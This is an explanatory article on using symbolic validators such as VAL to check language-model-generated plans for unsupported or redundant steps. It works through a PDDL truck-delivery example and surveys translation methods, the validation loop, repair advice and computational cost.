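# Checking language-model-generated plans for unsupported or unjustified steps with symbolic validators

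## Plans, preconditions and two kinds of faulty step

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a given situation to a goal. Programs called planners have long produced plans by searching a formal description of the world. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, now produce plans too, often in ordinary prose and for tasks that have no formal description. A symbolic validator is a program that checks a plan against explicit rules about what each action requires and changes. It simulates the plan to see whether every step can happen and whether the goal is met at the end.

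Language models have become good planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested several models on 360 new tasks, written in formal terms, from eight domains of a planning competition. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Language models don't guarantee that their plans are valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator before counting it. They accepted any valid plan, even if it took more steps than necessary. Few people can check 200 steps by reading them, and a step can be faulty in two ways. It may be impossible when the plan reaches it, or it may be possible but serve no purpose.

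### States, actions and valid plans

The usual way of describing actions comes from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave each action a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and assumed that all other facts stay the same. An earlier system had needed a separate axiom for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves.

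In its simplest form the scheme needs very little mathematics. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), its add effects add(*a*) and its delete effects del(*a*). The action is applicable in *s* if every precondition is in *s*, that is, if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Executing it gives the next state:

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

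The goal *G* is also a set of facts. A sequence of actions is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones produce. It is a valid plan if it is executable and every fact in *G* is true in the final state.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard notation for all this. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, in *PDDL*, wrote its manual as the committee of a 1998 planning competition, where rival planners needed a common input language. PDDL has since grown well beyond STRIPS, but the STRIPS part is enough here. This is the action of driving a truck along a road:

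```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (truck-at ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (truck-at ?from)) (truck-at ?to)))
```

Names with a question mark are blanks. Filling them with A and C gives the action "drive from A to C", which requires the truck to be at A and a road to lead from A to C. In the effect, `not` marks a deletion, so after the drive the truck is no longer at A but at C.

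Two conventions cause trouble later. The first is that predicates such as `truck-at` have no predefined meaning, as the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains. A validator has no built-in rule that a truck can be in only one place. The `not` in the action's effect enforces this, and without it the truck would be at both A and C, and the validator would accept plans it should reject. The second convention is that any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, so if the author forgets to list a road, the validator treats the road as nonexistent.

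The simplest form of STRIPS also allows only positive preconditions. Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, removed negative preconditions from STRIPS actions, so a rule like "the truck must be empty" needs its own fact, such as `truck-empty`, which loading deletes and unloading restores.

### The delivery example

Roads join three depots, A, B and C, each to each. A truck and a parcel are both at A. Someone asks a language model for a plan that delivers the parcel to B and has the truck back at A. The model's plan has six steps:

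1. Drive from A to C.
2. Drive from C to A.
3. Load the parcel at A.
4. Drive from A to B.
5. Unload the parcel at B.
6. Drive from B to A.

To check it we need a domain model, the formal list of actions with their preconditions and effects. This one has three actions, including `drive`, which is described above. `load` requires the truck and the parcel to be at the same depot. It deletes the fact that the parcel is at the depot and adds `parcel-in-truck`. `unload` requires the truck to be at the depot and the parcel to be in the truck. It deletes `parcel-in-truck` and adds the fact that the parcel is at the depot. The domain is a simplified relative of Transport, a competition domain that *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reproduces, including its road facts and actions for driving, picking up and dropping.

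The initial state contains `(truck-at A)`, `(parcel-at A)` and six road facts, because a two-way road takes one fact for each direction. The goal is `(and (parcel-at B) (truck-at A))`. The road facts never change, so the simulation only has to follow the truck and the parcel:

| Step | What it requires, apart from roads | Truck afterwards | Parcel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | at A | at A |
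| 1. Drive A to C | truck at A | at C | at A |
| 2. Drive C to A | truck at C | at A | at A |
| 3. Load at A | truck at A, parcel at A | at A | in truck |
| 4. Drive A to B | truck at A | at B | in truck |
| 5. Unload at B | truck at B, parcel in truck | at B | at B |
| 6. Drive B to A | truck at B | at A | at B |

The plan is valid because each step's preconditions hold when the step is reached, and both goal facts hold at the end. But the state after step 2 is identical to the state before step 1, so the trip to C achieves nothing. Without those two steps, the remaining four still form a valid plan, which is the shortest one possible.

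Deleting only step 1 or only step 2 breaks the plan. Without step 1, the truck is still at A when step 2 has it leave C. Without step 2, the truck is still at C when it has to load at A. Each step of the detour is necessary given the other, so the fault is harder to find than it looks on a map with three depots.

Two variants of the example are used later. The *missing-load plan* omits step 3 and keeps all the other steps. The truck makes its detour and drives to B, but the parcel is still at A. Unloading requires `parcel-in-truck`, which is false, so that step cannot happen.

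In the *short goal*, the plan is unchanged, but the formal goal is reduced to `(parcel-at B)` because whoever translated the request left out the truck's return. The six-step plan is still valid, but so is a plan that stops after step 5 and leaves the truck at B. Step 6, which the user explicitly asked for, can therefore be deleted without making the plan invalid. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a set of automatic repair routines, one of which cuts a plan off at the earliest state that satisfies the goal. Applied to the short goal, that routine would remove the truck's return trip and produce a plan that passes validation.

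### Unsupported, redundant and merely suboptimal

A step is *unsupported* if at least one of its preconditions is false when the plan reaches it. The unloading step in the missing-load plan is unsupported, although nothing is wrong with the step itself. A person would describe the fault as a missing loading step, while a simulation shows the same fault as an unloading step that cannot proceed. The step where a plan fails can be far from where the plan needs to be fixed.

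Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, point out that a run can reach its goal after an illegal step. The missing-load plan would do this in a simulator that applies effects without checking preconditions. The unloading step adds `(parcel-at B)`, but no step has deleted `(parcel-at A)`, so the parcel is now in two depots. Once the truck drives home, both goal facts are true, and a check of the final state alone would pass the plan.

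An unsupported step means at least that execution will stop partway. In the delivery example, this leaves the truck at B, empty and out of fuel. Stopping partway can be worse in other tasks, because some actions are irreversible. An unsupported step can still be physically possible, because preconditions express rules as well as physics. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a hospital domain in which beds can be dirty or blocked and wards must suit the patient. Nothing physical prevents someone from putting a patient in a dirty bed. In their online tests, they end the episode as soon as an action is inapplicable, on the grounds that such an action would be "unsafe, illegal or physically impossible" in a deployed system.

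A step is *redundant* if one can delete it, alone or together with others, and still have a valid plan. The idea is older than language models. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, by Fink and Yang, illustrates it with a plan for making tea by putting a tea bag in a cup, boiling water and pouring it in. If the water in the kettle is already hot, the boiling step is redundant. Redundancy therefore depends on the starting state, the goal and the rest of the plan, not just on the step itself.

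Some working definitions of redundancy for LLM agents assess steps one at a time. *LAMB* (2026) calls an action redundant if it reveals no new information, causes no task-relevant change and satisfies no precondition of a later step. Read literally, this definition doesn't count either step of the detour to C as redundant, because step 1 puts the truck at C, which step 2 requires, and step 2 puts it at A, which step 3 requires. The deletion test identifies the two steps as redundant because it allows both to be removed together.

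The clause about information covers incomplete knowledge, which the simple STRIPS picture leaves out. In STRIPS the state is fully known, so a trip to C to see whether the parcel is there counts as waste. The same trip may be sensible for an agent that does not know where the parcel is, and *LAMB* does not count exploration as redundant merely because a shorter route is clear in hindsight.

Even if a plan works, an approver may object to a redundant step, most obviously because it adds to the plan's cost. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025) add, drawing on earlier work, that plans without such steps are easier to explain. I think most approvers would be more concerned about the step having effects that nobody asked for.

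Their own example has four blocks on a table and the goal of putting block B on block A. The plan stacks block C on block D before moving B onto A. It is valid because the goal doesn't involve C or D, but it leaves C on D at the end. The delivery detour seems to leave no such side effect, because the formal state returns to what it was before the detour. That is partly an artefact of the domain model, which doesn't represent fuel, tolls or the time of day, or record that the truck was ever at location C. Someone approving the plan may well want to know why the truck went there.

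A plan can also be longer than necessary without containing any redundant step. Suppose the truck loads the parcel at A, drives to C, drives on to B, unloads, and returns directly to A. That takes five steps where four would do, but no step or group of steps can be removed, because the parcel has to be unloaded at B, the truck reaches B only from C, and it reaches C only by driving from A. The shorter plan uses a direct drive from A to B, which is not in this plan, so deleting steps cannot produce it. The five-step plan is merely *suboptimal*. Showing this requires finding a shorter plan, which means doing new planning.

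*ACPBench* (2024) notes that every action in an optimal plan is justified, meaning that the plan needs it. This assumes that every action has a positive cost, because a useless action with zero cost would not raise the plan's total cost. A plan in which every action is justified may still be far from optimal. For the approver, such a plan differs in kind from one with an unjustified action. Each leg of the route through C has an identifiable purpose, whereas the trip to C and back has none in the plan. There may also be a good reason for the route through C, such as roadworks, that the domain model leaves out.

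Checkers that replace the symbolic validator with a second language model separate the same two faults, but their verdicts rest on that model's judgement. The judge prompt in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) provides one tag for actions to remove and another for missing actions. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), the model assesses separately whether an action's prerequisites are complete and whether the action is necessary.

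### The checking process

A person or a language model first translates the request, the situation and the written plan into PDDL. A validator such as VAL then simulates the plan and reports whether it is valid and, if not, where it fails. If the plan is valid, a further analysis traces its causal links, each of which records that one step makes true a fact that a later step or the goal needs, and tests which steps can be removed. This analysis comes after validation because "still valid without the step" means little for a plan that was never valid. The findings can then be returned to the language model as criticism for another attempt, which is called LLM-Modulo when external checkers decide what to accept. Simulation and deletion tests are exact with respect to the domain model and goal they receive, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas,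 Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what agents may do, identifies translation as the bottleneck.

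## Turning a written plan into formal actions

A validator reads actions such as `(drive A C)`, while a language model writing in ordinary prose may put "head over to C first". A person or a program has to convert the prose into formal actions before the validator can check the plan. Papers on the subject often call all such work translation, but it covers three jobs, and the user has to trust something different in each.

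### Three translation jobs

The smallest translation task covers only the plan's steps. An expert has already written the domain model, the initial state and the goal, and the translator matches each sentence to the formal action it describes. The user must trust both the expert's files and the translator's matches.

A larger job is to translate the goal and the initial state as well. PDDL keeps these in a problem file, which is separate from the domain model and lists the objects, initial facts and goal of one task. An expert still supplies the rules for actions, but the user now depends on a machine's description of the situation. Errors in this description can be hard to notice. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) points out that a generated problem file can be well formed and solvable but still misstate where things start or what the user wants. The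 short goal in the delivery example produces such a file because it omits the truck's return.

The largest job is to write the domain model too. The language model must then specify, for example, what loading requires and what driving changes, and a mistake affects the verdict on every plan that uses the action. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn the plan, the initial state, the action rules and the goal into input for NuSMV, a program that checks formal models of systems. GPT-5's output was unusable for 6.87% of the plans. On the rest, the verdict on whether the plan was valid was right 95.89% of the time. Asking GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid was more accurate, at 99.59%. The formal version gives a person something to inspect, but some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting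 the plan.

### Routes from sentences to actions

The strictest of several established methods for the smallest job leaves the translator almost nothing to decide. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, puts the rules and a solved example in the prompt and requires each action on its own line. A tag marks the end of the plan, so the parser can ignore any commentary. The parser matches each line to an action template, turning "unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block" into `(unstack yellow orange)`. A looser version takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. If the parser cannot reasonably extract a plan, PlanBench marks the answer as incorrect, so a formatting error is scored the same as an impossible plan.

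*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) extends PlanBench and keeps its rule-based parsing so that any errors come from the model that wrote the plan. Its parser is more flexible than PlanBench's, and in the logistics tasks it converts both "t0" and "truck0" to the formal name `t0`. But someone has to anticipate each variant, and "the first truck" would presumably still fail.

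Another option is to parse the plan with a grammar. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as a list of names between parentheses, and its parser discards any token that does not fit, so it can extract the actions from an answer that also contains explanation. With two examples in the prompt, parsing errors were negligible except for Llama 3.1 8B on one task, where it made up objects outside the naming convention in four cases and repeated the same actions until it reached its length limit in five. This kind of grammar checks only form, so `(load Z)` passes even if there is no depot Z, and a later check has to catch the error. A step written in plain prose is more worrying, because the parser would discard it and leave no sign in the plan that it was there.

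Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, a benchmark for planning under constraints, never discard a step. Their verifier goes through the plan in order:

1. If the step follows the required format, extract the action.
2. Otherwise, replace the step with the domain action at the smallest edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.
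3. Simulate the action, and report the plan as invalid if it cannot be applied or breaks a constraint.
4. After the last step, test the goal and compare the plan's length with the shortest possible.

The second rule always produces an answer, because it picks the nearest action and has no cut-off for a bad match. Actions with similar spellings can also have opposite meanings, such as "load B" and "unload B", which are two letters apart. How much this matters depends on how often the verifier needs the rule. Mantenoglou and colleagues counted the plans that they could not map directly, for problems with one, five and ten constraints. For GPT-5 and o3, the share never exceeded 3%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was just as low in four domains but was between 70% and 81% in AlfWorld, a set of household tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reached 96% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In those last two cases,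 the verdict usually applied to a plan that the verifier had partly rewritten.

Matching by meaning goes back at least to Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. They worked with VirtualHome, a simulated household, where a model might write "open TV" when the simulator only knows how to switch one on. A second, smaller language model converted every phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a phrase *p* and an allowed action *a*, with embeddings *f*(*p*) and *f*(*a*), the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

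*C*(*p*, *a*) = *f*(*p*) · *f*(*a*) / (‖*f*(*p*)‖ ‖*f*(*a*)‖)

The system compared each phrase with all 47,522 actions that the simulator allows. It scored each pairing by combining the similarity between the phrase and the action with the planning model's probability for the phrase. It then added the action with the best score to the prompt, so the model wrote its next step as a continuation of the translated plan. If the best score fell below a threshold, the plan ended.

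The share of plans that the simulator could execute rose from 7.79% to 73.05% for GPT-3 and from 18.07% to 78.57% for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. But the share that human annotators thought would complete the task fell from 77.86% to 66.13% for GPT-3 and from 64.87% to 54.88% for Codex. Besides translating the steps, the system picked a more relevant example for the prompt. Without the translation step, the simulator could still execute 36.04% of GPT-3's plans.

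Huang and colleagues found two main reasons for the loss. The matching handled compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and some plans ended early because the simulator had no suitable action. The translation may be worth this loss for a robot that has to act, but not for a checker. It moves the plan closer to what the simulator allows, when the checker is supposed to find out whether the original plan was allowed.

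*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method, combined with step-by-step reasoning, as a baseline. On three new sets of VirtualHome tasks, this baseline had success rates of 75.5%, 46.0% and 73.4%. The paper's own system, in which a language model writes the preconditions and effects as Python functions instead of PDDL, reached 85.1%, 71.4% and 74.7%.

The most flexible translator is a large language model. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) use one to rewrite plans for a test environment whose actions have different parameters. They prompt it to choose the parameters closest in meaning and to leave any action missing from the environment's list unchanged. The second instruction is sensible because it keeps unknown actions visible instead of turning them into known ones. When they gave the translator correct plans, 98.1% still solved the problem after translation.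 Those plans were already in formal notation, however, and translating prose requires much more guesswork.

The table shows how each route would treat four common irregularities.

| Route | Misspelt object | Unknown action | Implied step | Two actions in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Fails unless someone listed the variant | Fails | Not added | Fails |
| Grammar | Passes if it has the form of a name | Passes in parentheses, vanishes in prose | Not added | Vanishes in prose |
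| Edit distance | Becomes the nearest spelling | Becomes the nearest spelling | Not added | Becomes one action |
| Embeddings | Becomes the nearest meaning | Becomes the nearest meaning, or ends the plan | Not added | Becomes one action |
| Language model | Usually corrected | Depends on the prompt | May be added | May be split |

### "Take the parcel to B"

Suppose the model had condensed its delivery plan to two lines, "Take the parcel to B" and "Drive back to A". The first line doesn't mention loading, but a person would still read it as three actions: load at A, drive from A to B, and unload at B. Adding the drive back to A gives the four-step plan without the detour.

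A strict parser has no template that starts with "take", so it fails, and under PlanBench's rule the whole plan counts as wrong. This is harsh, since a driver could easily follow the plan, but the user can see what happened and rephrase the line.

A nearest-match parser has to return one action. In lower case, the 20-character sentence is closest to "drive a b" and "drive c b", each 15 edits away. Loading or unloading at any depot takes at least 17 edits. The parser therefore returns a drive action, and the parcel stays at A. If it picks "drive c b", the simulation fails immediately because the truck is not at C. Needing 15 edits for a 20-character sentence means that almost nothing matched, and a threshold like the one in Huang and colleagues' system could have made the parser reject the sentence.

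A language-model translator can return all three actions and take the starting depot from the initial state. It has to add a loading step that the text doesn't contain, which is fair here because taking a parcel somewhere includes picking it up. The missing-load plan, however, lists every step except the loading, so a translator that added the step there would repair the fault that the check was meant to find. One workable rule lets the translator split a sentence into several actions, but requires it to record which sentence each action came from and forbids any action without one. Someone still has to judge how much a word like "take" includes.

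Faithful translations can also differ, because the same journey can be written in more than one notation. In the earlier example, the loaded truck goes from A through C to B. No step is redundant, but only because `drive` names its starting point. Laule and colleagues use environments that favor shorter actions, which name only the destination, so the two legs become "drive to C" and "drive to B". Without the first action, the truck drives directly from A to B and the plan still works. The same detour is therefore merely suboptimal in one notation but contains a redundant step in the other.

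### Producing and repairing goals and domain models

Goals are the part of the problem file that language models seem to translate best. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six language models from 2025 a domain model, a list of objects and 90 goals written by staff at a video game testing company. More than half of the goals came from people with no experience of PDDL. The models translated 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and only one response in the experiment had invalid syntax.

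Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express in the given domain, as "deliver the parcel undamaged" would be in a domain model with no predicate for damage. The models should have said so, but each invented a formal goal for two to four of these 45 requests. They invented many more with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. An invented goal is dangerous in a checker because it looks like any other goal, and a plan can satisfy it.

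Error messages can help a model that writes the entire problem file. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the domain model fixed and run each generated file through a validator and then a planner. If either step fails, the system turns the messages into instructions for a small edit, repeating this for at most five rounds. Their example is a logistics problem that omits the connection between two places. The file is well formed, but no vehicle can move, so the planner finds no plan and its diagnostics point to the missing connection.

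The loop added less than this example suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the planner's success rate was 9.7% at first, 80.1% after further training on such problems, and 80.7% with the loop added. For another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the training lowered the rate from 37.5% to 29.7%, and the loop raised it back to 37.6%. The task descriptions were also easier than ordinary requests, because Jiang and colleagues generated them from templates that stated every object, initial fact and goal condition.

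A more basic limitation of planner messages is that they reveal only errors that prevent planning. A missing road can prevent planning, but a missing goal fact makes the problem easier, so the planner succeeds and there is no message to act on.

PDDLCoder is designed to catch some of these silent errors, and it has the largest task, writing both the domain model and the problem file. It starts from a prose description that names the available actions but omits their preconditions and effects. A language model agent then chooses among several tools for up to 50 rounds. It can create, read and edit the two files, and the system rejects any edit in which VAL's parser finds a syntax error. Another tool runs the first stage of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, as a stricter syntax test. A third uses Fast Downward to search for a plan. If no plan exists, the tool reports how many facts and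 actions are reachable, which actions have impossible preconditions and whether the goal can be satisfied.

The last tool is for PDDL files that work but describe the wrong task. It passes the plan to a second language model, the PlanAgent, which sees the prose description and the plan but not the PDDL files. Laule and colleagues withhold the files so that the PlanAgent judges whether the steps make sense in the task itself. They also instruct it not to comment on redundant moves, so it looks only for unsupported steps, not unjustified ones.

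The PDDLCoder evaluation used 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps, and ran each plan in a separate environment that had the correct rules. With the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems. Two earlier systems for generating PDDL, NL2Plan and VML_PDDL, solved 45.3% and 34.9%. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% when it wrote the plans directly, with step-by-step reasoning and no PDDL. PDDLCoder's results depended heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31b solved 65 of the 106 problems with it, and Llama 4 Scout solved none.

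Without the PlanAgent, the number solved fell from 95 to 73. A version that called the same tools in a fixed order solved 60. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little. The largest drop, from 93.3% to 40%, was in a domain where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs.

In one run in that domain, the agent's first domain model allowed the arm to pick up any ring on a peg. The planner therefore put the yellow ring on top of the green one and then took the green ring from underneath. Both files were well formed, and the plan was valid under them. The PlanAgent reported that the arm would pick up the yellow ring instead. The agent then added a fact, `peg_empty`, and required a peg to be empty before the arm could place a ring on it. The next plan had 15 actions instead of 11, and it worked in the test environment.

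This repair shows that a domain model can work for planning and still be unsuitable for checking plans. The new rule forbids all stacking, which the task description does not forbid. This did no harm here because the planner found a plan without stacking. But if a person or another language model wrote a plan that briefly rested one ring on another, a validator using this domain model would reject it. The 89.6% measures how often the files led to one workable plan, and Laule and colleagues do not claim that the files are equivalent to the correct ones.

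A better test for a checker's domain model is whether it accepts plans that should work (positive plans) and rejects plans that should not (negative plans). *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines repair in these terms, with a faulty domain model and a set of positive and negative plans as the input and a set of small edits to the model as the solution. In the delivery example, suppose `drive` lacks its delete effect, so that the truck remains at A after leaving for B. The good four-step plan still passes, so it does not expose the error. A negative plan that drives from A to B, loads at A, and unloads at B does. It should fail at the second step because the truck is no longer at A, but the faulty model accepts all three steps, and both goal facts are true at the end. For the pegs, a positive plan that stacks two rings would expose the rule that is too strict.

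## How a validator tests each step

Once the domain model, the problem and the plan are all in PDDL, a validator can simulate the plan without having to interpret ordinary language. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox presented in *VAL* (2004). It began as a tool for the 2002 planning competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans. Howey and Long (2003) explain in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that an automatic validator became possible because the competition had defined its language precisely enough for people to agree on what a valid plan was. The planning group at King's College London keeps VAL's code in a public GitHub repository, and *VAL.js* makes it available to JavaScript programs.

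### From three files to a list of actions

VAL takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan file. It parses them first, so a missing parenthesis can end the check before VAL simulates the plan. The parser is also a separate program, and the *Troubleshooting* page for a Linköping University planning course lists it as one of the two most useful tools in the package.

A file can follow the grammar and still make no sense, for example if the domain model defines two actions called `drive` or uses a misspelt predicate, such as `truk-at`, that it never declares. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) formalised requirements that rule out such errors. For example, action names must be unique, and the domain must declare every predicate and apply it only to objects of a suitable type.

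The validator then turns each line of the plan into an action. For `(unload B)`, it looks up `unload` in the domain model, checks that the action takes one argument and that the problem contains an object B, and substitutes B for the action's parameter. If the domain defines types, the validator also checks that each argument has the right type. In the logistics domain that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use, `load-truck` takes a package, a truck and a location, in that order. A line that swaps the package and the truck is ill formed, so the validator can reject it without checking preconditions.

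Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues treat an ill-formed line differently from an inapplicable action. In their online tests, an agent that names an unknown object gets an error message and can try again, because the world hasn't changed. In a complete plan written in advance, one such line makes the whole plan malformed.

### The core loop

In the STRIPS notation of the first section, with *n* steps in the plan, the rest of the check fits in a few lines:

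```
s ← initial state
for i = 1 to n:
    if step i has an unknown name or unsuitable arguments:
        stop: "step i is ill formed"
    a ← the action in step i, with its blanks filled in
    missing ← pre(a) \ s
    if missing is not empty:
        stop: "step i is unsupported", missing
    s ← (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
missing ← G \ s
if missing is not empty:
    stop: "goal not reached", missing
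stop: "valid"
```

A plan can fail in three ways, which match the three kinds of feedback that *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) takes from the validator VAL: illegal parameters, unmet preconditions and unmet goal conditions. The validator applies an action's deletions before its additions, so a fact that the action both deletes and adds is true afterwards. It tests the goal only after the last step, so a goal fact that was true earlier but is false at the end doesn't count.

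If the program keeps the state in a hash table, looking up a fact takes about the same time however many facts there are. The running time is then proportional to

|*s*₀| + Σᵢ (|pre(*a*ᵢ)| + |add(*a*ᵢ)| + |del(*a*ᵢ)|) + |*G*|

where *s*₀ is the initial state and the sum runs over the steps of the plan. After loading the initial state, the six-step delivery plan needs 14 lookups, 12 for preconditions and 2 for the goal, and 12 changes to the state. Preconditions that contain "or" or "for all" take longer to evaluate, but the validator still evaluates them for one plan only.

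### The delivery plan with and without its loading step

VAL's detailed report lists what each step deletes and adds. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues print a real one, for a plan that moves traffic between servers. The report below is an illustration in the same format for the six-step delivery plan, with steps 2 to 5 left out:

```
Checking next happening (time 1)
Deleting (truck-at a)
Adding (truck-at c)
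...
Checking next happening (time 6)
Deleting (truck-at b)
Adding (truck-at a)
Plan executed successfully - checking goal
Plan valid
Final value: 6
```

A "happening" is a moment at which one or more actions take place, and in a simple sequence each step has its own. The final value here is the number of steps. The report contains no warning about the trip to C. A careful reader could notice that step 2 undoes step 1, but the loop never compares a state with earlier ones.

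The missing-load plan has five steps, and unloading is now step 4. The end of its report would look roughly like this, again as an illustration:

```
Checking next happening (time 4)
Plan failed because of unsatisfied precondition in:
(unload b)

Plan Repair Advice:
(unload b) has an unsatisfied precondition at time 4
(Set (parcel-in-truck) to true)
```

The truck is at B, as unloading requires, but the parcel isn't in it. The loop stops there and never tests the drive home. Armony and colleagues measure the share of the plan that comes before the first violation, which here is 3/5, or 0.6. This shows how far execution would get, but it is a poor guide to how much repair the plan needs, since one extra step would fix it.

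A validator could continue after a failed step to look for more faults, but only the first failure is independent of whether it skips that step or applies its effects anyway. If it skips the unloading, the parcel is missing from B at the end, but if it applies the effects, both goal facts are true.

### Advice on repair

Without any options, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose option adds which actions failed, and Howey and colleagues thought even this was of limited use. Their example is a factory machine with a complicated precondition for starting, where the only thing wrong is that nobody has switched the machine on. They therefore added advice, which VAL derives from the precondition and the current state:

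- For a required fact that is false, set it to true. For a forbidden fact that is true, set it to false.
- For conditions joined by "and", follow the advice for every part that fails.
- For conditions joined by "or", follow the advice for at least one part.

The advice identifies which facts to change, but not which actions would change them. In the delivery domain, only `load` can put the parcel in the truck, so the missing action is obvious, but where to insert it is less obvious. Loading would work at the start or after the truck returns from C, but not directly before step 4, where the advice applies, because by then the truck is at B and the parcel is still at A. Howey and colleagues point out that finding a repair is as hard as planning in the worst case. Their system makes simple repairs automatically, for instance when only one action could achieve the condition, and leaves other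 choices to a person.

Some repair advice is impossible to follow. In the hospital domain of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a patient may move to a bed only if the patient doesn't need isolation or the bed is an isolation bed. Suppose a plan puts an infectious patient in an ordinary bed. Under the rules above, the advice is to end the patient's need for isolation or turn the bed into an isolation bed, but the domain has no action that does either. The sensible repair is to change the failed step so that the patient moves to an isolation bed.

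### What a pass proves

If the validator itself is correct, a pass proves that the plan is valid for the domain model, initial state and goal that the validator received. This means that if the world starts as the problem file describes and actions work as the domain model describes, every step can happen in order and the goal holds at the end. The result is exact and applies to that one sequence of actions.

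A plan can pass even when the model doesn't match the world. If the road from A to B is closed but still in the problem file, the delivery plan passes. Lin, Shome and colleagues correct a flawed model using negative plans that it wrongly accepts. A plan can also pass when the stated goal isn't what the user meant. Under the short goal, a plan that leaves the truck at B passes. A plan can also pass with unneeded steps, such as the trip to C.

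A step can fail because the domain model is wrong, even if the plan is right. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses VAL to test domain models generated by a language model, checking whether plans that are valid in the correct domain also run in the generated one. If an action is inapplicable, the generated model may have a wrong precondition for that action or a missing effect for an earlier one. VAL would report the same failure if the model were right and the plan wrong, so the user has to work out which to fix.

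### Why checking is cheaper than planning

Abdulaziz and Lammich timed VAL on plans from 27 competition domains, and the slowest check took 0.628 seconds. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, VAL confirmed a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 had written for an elevator problem. The conventional planners in that study had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task, but often found a plan within seconds.

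A validator follows one path through the possible states, while a planner has to find one. The delivery example has only 12 reachable states, because the truck can be at three depots and the parcel can be at three depots or in the truck. With ten parcels and a truck that can carry them all, there are 3 × 4¹⁰ states, or more than three million, and with twenty parcels there are more than three trillion. Good planners avoid visiting most of these states, and this task stays easy, but no known method avoids the growth in every domain.

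*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1991 result by Bylander that planning is PSPACE-complete in general. This means that planning can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

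A validator can check a plan quickly for its length, but some problems with short descriptions have only very long plans. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a plan for 20 disks has over a million steps, and a validator has to check them all. People rarely ask language models for plans anywhere near that long.

For ordinary plans, the check takes little enough computation to repeat before every action. In the agent environment that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built, whenever an agent proposes an action, VAL re-validates all of the agent's earlier actions followed by the new one. For the longest optimal plan in their tests, which has 63 steps, this requires 2,016 step checks instead of 63. The benefit is that the same program checks both the agents and the plans written in advance.

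### Time, numbers and continuous change

VAL also covers PDDL features beyond simple sequences, such as numbers, which let a state contain quantities as well as facts and a precondition be a comparison. In the server domain of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an agent may switch off a server only if its load is zero. If the agent tries to switch off a server with a load of 1, the error message gives the comparison and the current value. A delivery domain could represent fuel in the same way.

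An action with a duration can have conditions at its start, at its end and throughout. VAL splits the action into an instantaneous start and end, and checks that the lasting conditions, called invariants, hold in between. For example, unloading might take five minutes and require the truck to stay at B the whole time. If the truck leaves after two minutes, the unloading starts correctly but the truck's departure breaks the invariant. Actions may also overlap, and VAL checks that actions at the same instant don't interfere.

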